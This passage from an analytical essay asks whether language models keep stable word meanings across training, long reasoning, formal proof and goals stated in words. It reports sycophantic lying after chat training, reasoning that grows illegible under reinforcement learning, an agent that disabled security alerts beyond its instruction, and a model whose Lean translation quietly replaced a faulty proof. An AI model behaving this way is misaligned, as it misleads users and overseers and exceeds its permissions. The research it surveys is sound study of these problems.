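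But a direction can keep working on simple statements while becoming worse at detecting other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues compared how well directions fitted to ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies before and after chatbot training. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that this may help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than the models they come from, although the experiment doesn't establish that the change in geometry causes the behaviour. Testing a direction on statements about cities therefore isn't enough to establish that "true" means the same to a model after further training.

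### Rewarding the answer and not the words

Reinforcement learning on outcomes could in principle alter the meanings of words more directly. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and developers can base its reward solely on whether the final answer is right. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of five attempts are right, the average is 0.4, so each right attempt gets +0.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4 (before rescaling). Training then makes every token in a right attempt more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing to the answer.

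Suppose a model began to swap the words "increase" and "decrease" in its reasoning, but always corrected for the swap in its answer. A reward based only on the answer would stay the same, so it would not hold the words to their public meanings. Pretraining would penalise the swap, because the model would have to predict text by people who use the words normally. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that it then reads, so how it uses the words and how it interprets them can change together.

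Other factors help keep the model's use of words stable. The model starts with the habits it learned in pretraining, and a strange word is unlikely to become common unless the model writes it during training. Developers can penalise text that is hard to read. They can also discourage unusual word choices by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the model and an earlier copy of it. If the copy gave "marinade" a probability of 0.0001 at some point in a sentence and the new model gives it 0.5, the divergence there is about 3.9 (assuming the other words keep their relative probabilities), compared with 0 if nothing had changed.

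#### Strange words in practice

Reasoning models sometimes write strangely. The post *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* cites the words "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Its own experiments trained small models that already wrote out their reasoning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

Strange words appeared mainly when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. With only two candidates, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases a token's probability from 1% to about 4.5%. In runs at 1.5, some of which also rewarded varied output, the models increasingly inserted words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" into their reasoning, while their accuracy held steady or rose. Some of the same words turned up in independent runs.

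These words don't seem to have gained new meanings. The steps needed for the answer remained readable between them, and the models appeared to have learned to ignore the strange words. Occasionally one replaced a name or a phrase that introduced the next step, but the answer didn't seem to depend on it. When the researchers reversed the KL penalty to reward departures from the earlier model, the models often solved the problem in ordinary words and then added long strings of random or repeated tokens. Adding filler was apparently an easier way to diverge than redefining words. These were small models under partly unrealistic conditions, so larger models with longer training might still learn to use such words.

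In an earlier experiment, DeepSeek's R1, a much larger reasoning model, often produced much worse gibberish on difficult science questions, probably because the company hosting the model had set it up incorrectly. For *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different host. The share of responses that another model rated 7 or higher for illegibility fell from 20% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. The researcher who ran the earlier experiment largely accepted the hosting explanation but noted that a model could still get some use out of text that people find hard to follow.

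To show that a word had acquired a private meaning, one would have to replace it with its supposed meaning. If "marinade" had come to mean "think about this for longer", replacing it with that phrase should leave the model's answers unchanged, while deleting it should make them worse.

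## What an unstable frame would do to reasoning, and what is observed

Reasoning goes wrong when a word changes its meaning between steps, a mistake called equivocation. For example, every bank lends money and the river has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the river has two lenders. Equivocation is the most direct way an unstable semantic frame could damage a model's reasoning. A model may organise its concepts differently from its predecessor, but that difference doesn't cause equivocation, because the model isn't retrained during an argument. To avoid equivocation, the model has to keep each word's role in inference the same from one sentence to the next, however the question is phrased and however long the argument is.

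If words didn't keep their roles, a model's answers would change when someone reworded a question or renamed the things in it. The model would define a concept correctly and then misapply it, or give contradictory answers to logically linked questions. Its errors would also accumulate as its reasoning got longer. But a reasoner whose meanings are perfectly stable can fail in all these ways too, through carelessness or by misjudging what someone wants, so such a failure isn't enough to show that a meaning has shifted.

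### How small slips add up

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making a slip at each step, and a single slip spoils the result. The chance of completing n steps without a slip is 0.999ⁿ, or 37% for 1,000 steps. If a checker catches 99% of slips and the model correctly redoes those steps, the chance of an uncaught slip falls to 0.001% per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one rises to 99%.

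| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checker | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Checker catches 99% of slips | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| Checker catches 99% of half the slips and none of the others | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used the calculation in the first row to argue that models that write one token at a time can't be reliable over long answers. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes and that mistakes are independent, so making one doesn't change the chance of making another.

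Slips that come from misunderstood words are probably not independent. Suppose a model misunderstands a key term throughout 1% of its attempts, slipping at one step in ten, and never slips in the rest. The slip rate still averages 0.1% per step, but the slips all fall in the same few attempts, and the other 99% succeed. Meanings that kept shifting at random would instead produce the steep decline in the first row.

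A checker's errors can also be correlated with the model's. If the checker is a copy of the model, it may share the model's misunderstanding and approve the faulty step. The last row of the table assumes that half of all slips escape the checker for this reason, which lowers the success rate at 1,000 steps from 99% to 60%.

### Rewording and renaming

Haller and colleagues found that classifiers that use a model's vectors to tell whether a statement is true do worse as the wording becomes more unusual. Renaming is a cleaner test of reasoning, because it can leave the logic of a problem untouched. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks according to fixed rules. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati used a version that keeps the rules but gives the actions names like "attack" and "feast". In 2024 they found that o1-preview, OpenAI's first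 reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. It solved 37.3% when random strings of letters replaced the words, so misleading associations with words like "attack" can't explain the whole drop.

A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp made a similar comparison with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a wider range of planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA, a program built for planning. All three models did worse after the renaming, but by less than researchers had reported for earlier models.

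This is a real failure of stability, because the model was given all the rules, and a reasoner that used only those rules would have scored the same with any words. But the result also counts against the view that words mean nothing to a model. Removing the familiar words could lower the score only if they had been helping, presumably through the relations between stacking, holding and clearing that the model had learned from text. People rely on familiar words too. Most fail an abstract version of the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle, which asks them which cards they must turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken, but most succeed when the rule is about who is old enough to drink beer.

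### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can explain what a sonnet is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether this also holds for language models. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that labels every relevant piece of text valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. A model that can misunderstand in other ways might answer those questions correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

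The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether given examples fitted a concept, write examples of their own, and edit others so that they did or didn't fit. Even after defining a concept correctly, they got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples they were given to classify. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

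Such errors could come from a concept that shifts between uses or from a concept that is stable but wrong. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate query which of the two the text was. In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and later graded the answers. A Claude model correctly answered that the great-grandchildren of two brothers are third cousins, but then disagreed with its own answer. These are some of the results, converted back to plain error rates:

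| Model | Misjudged given examples | Misjudged its own examples | Misgraded its own answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | – | 1.5% | 33% |

(Guessing would give 50% in every column.)

The paper concludes that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with itself about its own examples, even though it misjudged examples it hadn't written nearly as often as GPT-4o did. Its concepts may have been stable but slightly wrong, or those examples may have been hard for some other reason. The two tests of consistency also rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 did well on one and worst of these five on the other, so the tests can't both be good measures of how stable a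 model's concepts are.

Comparing GPT-4o with o3-mini is more useful for the question about training objectives. OpenAI made both models, and both began by learning to predict text, yet GPT-4o misjudged 32% of its own examples and o3-mini only 1.5%. Unlike GPT-4o, o3-mini reasons in writing before it answers. The statistical objective alone therefore can't explain GPT-4o's inconsistency.

The study has no human comparison group. The researchers argue from examples that people who understood a concept wouldn't make such mistakes, but plenty of students can define iambic pentameter and still write lines that don't scan. Models also have difficulty with rhyme because they learn from written tokens and never hear a word, which has little to do with concepts. Other labels depend on judgement, such as whether a post on a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" displays a particular psychological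 bias. All of the models studied are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones.

### One fact, two mechanisms

According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. In early 2026, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson suggested that this kind of separation might explain why a model contradicts itself. He compared an inconsistent model to a book that recommends pizza on page 5 and pasta on page 17, since it makes no sense to ask which one the book really prefers.

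Separate mechanisms can contradict each other, but they needn't do so often. If each mechanism is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 2% of yes/no questions. Training also pushes both towards the same answers, because texts that describe yellow bananas and texts that affirm that bananas are yellow are about the same world. People also have separate mechanisms for some knowledge. A skilled typist can hit the right keys without being able to say where the letters are on the keyboard. The banana finding is therefore better evidence that models lack a single internal frame than that their answers are unreliable.

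### Small worlds with inconsistent maps

The Othello network's record of the board was early evidence that a model trained only to predict can represent a small world coherently. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If two series of turns lead to the same street corner, a model with a coherent map should treat the same later turns as possible after both. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always predicted a legal next turn, but the street map that best fitted their predictions contained many streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced detours, reduced one model's share of valid routes from almost 100% to about two thirds.

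In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best described its answers looked nothing like Newton's and varied from one sample of solar systems to another.

These models predicted well without a consistent frame, and the taxi model failed as soon as conditions changed. But these networks were trained from scratch on one kind of data, like the ones that each drew a single skull. More varied training data seems to help, since taxi models trained on random routes had more coherent maps than those trained on efficient routes. The studies are good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent map, but weaker evidence about what models trained on most of the world's text have learned.

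### Long conversations and long tasks

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several messages. On six kinds of task, the 15 models they tested scored 39% lower on average than when they had the full instructions from the start. Their best attempts were somewhat worse, but most of the loss came from greater variation between attempts at the same task. When the pieces arrived together in one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a solution too early and then rely on it too much.

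From the outside, this can look like a meaning that drifts during a conversation. The cause seems to be closer to the opposite, since an early interpretation persists when the model should have dropped it. (The factuality directions that flipped in Gemma did so in conversations that took a side, whereas these simulated users only held back details.)

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the performance loss to a gap between what users intend and what models take them to intend, not to an inability to do the tasks. Their method for closing this gap significantly reduced the loss in a range of models. This supports their diagnosis, although working out what someone wants from incomplete instructions is also an ability.

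Long tasks are a more direct test of whether errors accumulate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks had been about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reached up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. If failures occur at a constant rate, as the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed, a one-hour horizon means a 50% chance of failure in each hour's worth of work, and a 27-hour horizon means a 2.5% chance.

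So errors do accumulate. On the same assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than about 23 minutes. But the failure rate fell by a factor of about 20 in 20 months, even though training still began with next-token prediction. That drop would be hard to explain if the objective itself caused a high error rate.

### What a proof checker fixes

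METR's longest horizons come from tasks with checkable answers. The most thorough way to check an argument is with a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which people or models write definitions, statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, illustrates it with odd numbers in *Lean* (2026). A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove that 7 is odd, one supplies k = 3. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, computes 2 × 3 + 1 and accepts the proof. It would reject k = 4, which gives 9.

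General statements work the same way. To prove that the product of two odd numbers is odd, one writes them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and supplies k = 2ab + a + b, because

(2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1

"Odd" stands for the same formula wherever it occurs, even thousands of lines later. While a model writes Lean code, its associations with the word may shift towards "strange" and back. This could affect how quickly it finds a proof, but it couldn't make the kernel accept an invalid one.

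Lean therefore does the same job as the checker in the second row of the table, but better, because bugs in Lean are rare and it doesn't share the model's misunderstandings. It is also separate from the model, unlike the symbolic components that some designs build in. Its rapid feedback matters as much as its final check. A model that made an error in 1% of steps would complete a 1,000-step proof unaided about once in 23,000 attempts. If Lean identified each error immediately and the model retried that step, the proof would take only about ten extra steps.

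The method also applies to ordinary software. De Moura describes how, in early 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proving theorems translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

### The mathematics of 2026

In February 2026, a group of 11 mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Deepthink and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro offered a confident proof for every problem, but experts accepted only two. An unreleased OpenAI model did better. OpenAI thought at least six of the model's proofs were probably right, although mathematicians soon found possible holes in one.

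Bigger results came in the autumn. On September 8, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and released a Lean proof with a 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it because the paper was so hard to read. AI-written Lean code was already becoming routine. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted that Anthropic had fully formalised Fermat's Last Theorem the week before and "hardly caused a stir".

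In late October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that every algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) (Aaronson, 2026). For a million variables, that divides the exponent by about 3.7, ignoring constants.

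The refutation came with a Lean proof, and Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could therefore follow the idea and improve on it, which would have been difficult if the argument had made sense only as code. Anthropic published a separate refutation, and one of its own models had found the central algorithm.

#### Proofs without a certificate

These successes show what a model and a checker can do together, but they are weaker evidence that the model's own use of words is stable. With enough attempts and good feedback, even a fairly erratic model could produce a valid Lean proof. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are a better test of unaided reasoning.

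On October 6, OpenAI published a large collection of these, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean, put the share of papers with such code at about 45%. More than half of the manuscripts therefore relied on prose alone.

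A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch, in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. The withdrawals are a small example of the error arithmetic, since one mistake invalidated everything built on it. But any mathematician can make a sign error, and it doesn't suggest that the meaning of a word had changed.

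Together, the withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, since experts have examined only some of the manuscripts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in number theory and Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof.

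The collection is also selective, since OpenAI has said that its model failed to solve thousands of other problems, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model's reasoning succeeds. But it contains many long prose arguments that experts expect to hold up when checked, which would be surprising if models regularly used terms inconsistently.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what someone intended. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn that if the statement is mistranslated, a machine-checked proof can certify the wrong theorem. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. Anyone who writes "a − b" for natural numbers without knowing this may prove something about a different kind of subtraction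 than they intended.

Several readers discussed this risk in the comments on Fortnow's post. One pointed out that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised. Another thought that failure was more likely to come from a wrongly coded problem statement than from a bug in Lean.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that an argument's meaning can get lost in formalisation even when the theorem is right. They gave a GPT-6 model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted this proof could conclude that the faulty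 argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using the input's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's estimate. In another case, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs.

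The mismatch arises because a model translating a proof keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the original argument. If the original is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another proof. The critics' reasoning about objectives works well in these cases, because success didn't require preserving the argument's meaning and the model didn't preserve it.

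Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. No program can therefore translate all mathematical prose into formal statements correctly, but people translate ordinary statements without solving the worst case.

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, shows that experts can disagree about what a formal statement means. In October OpenAI announced a Lean proof that the theory exists mathematically, which it described as part of another Millennium Prize problem, and a committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem excludes this kind of existence. Roughly, the problem requires establishing the important properties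 of the limit of approximations to the theory, as well as showing that the limit exists. Even if Woit is right, the proof is valid. The disagreement is about whether "exists" means the same in the theorem as in the official problem, which Lean can't settle.

So a proof checker greatly reduces how much people have to check, but they still need to understand the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

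### Work without a checker

For many tasks, no one can write a formal statement. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. People would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance.

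Models of the same generation were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Unstable concepts could explain the contrast if they do harm only with terms like "promising research", which has no fixed definition, and not with terms like "odd", which has one. Other explanations are at least as likely. Developers can reward a model automatically for correct mathematics but have no comparable signal for good proposals, whose value may take years to become clear. Experts disagree about proposals, which limits how well anyone can match their labels. The judgement may also depend on things that the proposals don't mention, such as what other groups have already tried. Finally, TASTE counts every answer, whereas OpenAI published its successes and left out thousands of failures.

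To isolate the effect of unstable meanings, researchers could give a model explicit criteria for a good proposal, reword the proposals without changing their content, and count how many of its choices change. Choices that changed with the wording would be better evidence of an unstable concept than consistently bad choices, which would point to poor judgement.

### When instability leads to unreliable reasoning

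The lack of a stable frame would not necessarily make a model's reasoning unreliable. If "no stable frame" means that a model's words refer to nothing, none of the predictions follows, because they all concern how the model uses words, not what the words refer to. If it means that the model's concepts shift, the shifts would make reasoning unreliable only if they occurred within a piece of reasoning and affected its result. Models do show some shifts of this kind, particularly when someone replaces familiar words, but their results in mathematics and on long software tasks rule out the claim that such shifts make extended reasoning impossible.

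A narrower version of the argument is still plausible. Longer work will contain more undetected errors if the task depends on an informal concept, the model's use of that concept shifts during the work, and no independent check would reveal the shift. Much ordinary work depends on informal concepts and has no independent check. It is uncertain whether models' use of these concepts shifts during the work, because the studies that measured this directly used models that are now out of date, and several of their results can be explained without such a shift.

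## What an unstable frame implies for goals stated in words

People also use informal concepts to tell a model what to aim for. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to keep its patients healthy. The word "healthy" affects the agent's actions only through the network's own concepts of who is ill and what counts as an improvement. If those concepts change, the agent will pursue a different goal under the same instruction. This is harder to notice than a faulty proof, because every step towards the wrong goal may be correct.

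Small mismatches of this kind already occur. At OpenAI, a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.

A model can also apply the same rule differently depending on the text around it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models to judge whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule. In one case, the chatbot said that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule inside OpenAI's much longer Model Spec. All the models tested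 became less consistent as the set of rules grew, and the longer set almost always made them more lenient.

That one-sidedness suggests the meaning of "regulated advice" may not have changed. If the concept had drifted at random, it should sometimes have become stricter, whereas a judge with many rules to check will mostly err by missing violations. Either way, a developer who tests rules one at a time will overestimate how well a model applies them together.

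### When the model of the world changes

A more drastic change happens when an agent replaces the concepts used to define its goal. A seventeenth-century physician might have aimed to keep a patient's four humours in balance. Modern medicine has abandoned the idea of humours, so this goal doesn't determine what to do about a high cholesterol reading.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world, and its utility function scores each state by how desirable it is. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and its utility function would then have nothing to apply to.

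Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings could avoid the crisis, because any new model still has to predict those readings. But if the builders want a warm room, an agent that cares only about its thermometer reading could hold a match to the thermometer instead of heating the room.

De Blanc instead proposes a map φ from the new model's states to the old one's. The map is probabilistic, so one new state can correspond partly to several old ones. The agent then values a new state s by averaging over its old counterparts t:

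new utility of s = sum over t of [ φ(t given s) × old utility of t ]

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction and requires that either model be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, measured as KL divergence.

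He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. This is the best map from ten runs of the search, with the values it gives to de Blanc's goal and to a second goal added here for comparison:

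| Place in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Goal: right end | Goal: old place 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over correctly. The second goal is harder to translate because place 3 in the old corridor was both the third from the left and the second from the right, and nobody had to say which mattered. In the new corridor these are different places, and the map gives more weight to the second from the right. If the programmer had wanted the agent three places in from the left-hand door, the translation would be wrong. The method can't take the programmer's intention into account because it uses only the structure of the two models.

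De Blanc's goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors identify the right end in both models. No sensor identifies health that way. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also needs a complete list of states for both models, which nobody has for a neural network.

### Goals about things that nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that nearly all human goals are of the harder kind, because people care about latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly. For example, people can see a smile, but they care about whether the person is happy. They also want strangers they will never meet to actually be happy, and don't just want to believe it.

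Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killing when they don't. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. For example, someone in the Middle Ages couldn't have assessed a proposal for genetic engineering.

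What people value is defined within their own models of the world, which may be wrong, so an AI cannot always aim at the real thing instead of people's estimates of it. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, no fact about the world determines whether that wish is fulfilled. An AI that adopts the person's model will also adopt its errors, but a more accurate model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person cares about. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, the variables in someone's model correspond to.

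Language models have made part of this problem easier. To predict what people write about health, a model has to learn much about how they use the concept, including that a patient with normal test results can still be ill. It probably doesn't need to build the concept from rankings of pictures. Developers still have to ensure that the model acts on this concept rather than a cruder one that gives the same results in training. They also need the model to keep the concept when it learns something that the people who wrote its training text didn't know.

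### Concepts that any good model contains

Some concepts should survive such changes because every adequate model of the same observations must contain them in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions for this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. Alice wants to know when Bob's variable, whatever it is, will determine hers. Her variable Λ has to meet two conditions:

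- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose Alice has a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and she flips it in two batches of 1,000. Her variable is the coin's bias. She can tell the bias almost with certainty from either batch, since one bias gives about 900 heads and the other about 100. Once she knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. So the bias meets both conditions, apart from a negligible chance of error.

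Bob may never have thought about kinds of coin, and his variable might instead be the position of a hidden weight. The theorem requires only that it also explain everything the two batches have in common. If his variable did not determine the kind of coin, Bob could still learn something about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first, so the variable would not explain everything they have in common. It must therefore determine the kind of coin. It can also contain other information, such as what the weight is made of, but Alice can always work out her variable from his.

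Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his variable, because someone who has that record can't learn anything more about the second batch from the first. Alice can work out her variable from that record only if the first batch alone determines it. Bob could also use the complete record of the second batch, so the second batch alone must determine her variable too.

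#### The approximate version

In practice the conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss has one bit. If Bob's variable Λ satisfies mediation with an error of at most ε₁ bits, and a variable Λ′ of Alice's satisfies redundancy with an error of at most ε₂ bits, then

uncertainty about Λ′, given Λ ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

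Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The exact chance of heads mediates perfectly between the two batches, but it isn't exactly redundant, because it can be estimated from a batch of 1,000 flips only to within about 0.03. Whether the first batch had more heads than tails is a coarser fact, and it can nearly always be inferred from the second batch. If the chance of heads is 0.6, for example, the two batches will practically never have different majorities. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Since the mediation error is zero, the theorem guarantees that the exact chance of heads determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

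The coarse variable is easy to recover but explains less. Knowing only that most flips were heads, Alice can't tell whether to expect 550 heads next time or 950, so the majority fails mediation and isn't a natural latent. To survive translation, a concept must be coarse enough that different observations yield the same value for it and fine enough to explain what they have in common.

This guarantee holds only on average, which is a weakness for goals. Nearly all of the 0.058 bits come from coins that are almost fair. When a coin has a 0.51 chance of heads, about a quarter of batches will have more tails. An agent that only observes coins will seldom come across a nearly fair one, but an agent that acts on a goal changes which cases come up, and it may create many that are rare in the data on which the two models agree. Two concepts of health could match for nearly every patient today but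 differ on a treatment that nobody has tried yet.

The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, which no two trained models do exactly. It guarantees only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find out which words or internal states correspond to which variables.

### Concepts that may fail the conditions

Temperature is a good candidate for a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any region large enough to measure has nearly the same temperature, and distant regions have little else in common. "Tree" probably qualifies too, because you can learn a lot about one oak from another, whatever your theory of plants. The measured agreement between models on broad categories fits this, but doesn't show that the categories meet the two conditions.

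Other everyday concepts look less promising. Whether a bicycle is stolen depends on its history and on the law, so inspecting its frame or wheels doesn't reveal the answer. The concept might still be redundant across receipts, police records and the owner's memory, so whether it meets the conditions depends on which observations one chooses. Health fails the redundancy condition in a different way. A heart scan gives little information about a patient's mood or hearing, and no single organ determines how healthy the patient is overall. Doctors can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a deaf person, or someone whose diabetes is well controlled, counts as healthy.

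Moral concepts raise a further difficulty because two people might make identical predictions about who will pay a tax and what it will fund, but disagree about whether it is fair. The natural latent conditions concern what a variable explains about observations, and here fairness may explain nothing that the other facts don't. A model can learn how English speakers use "fair" from what they write. But a goal that relies on this usage is a goal to do what people call fair, and in the past that goal would have permitted many practices that people now condemn.

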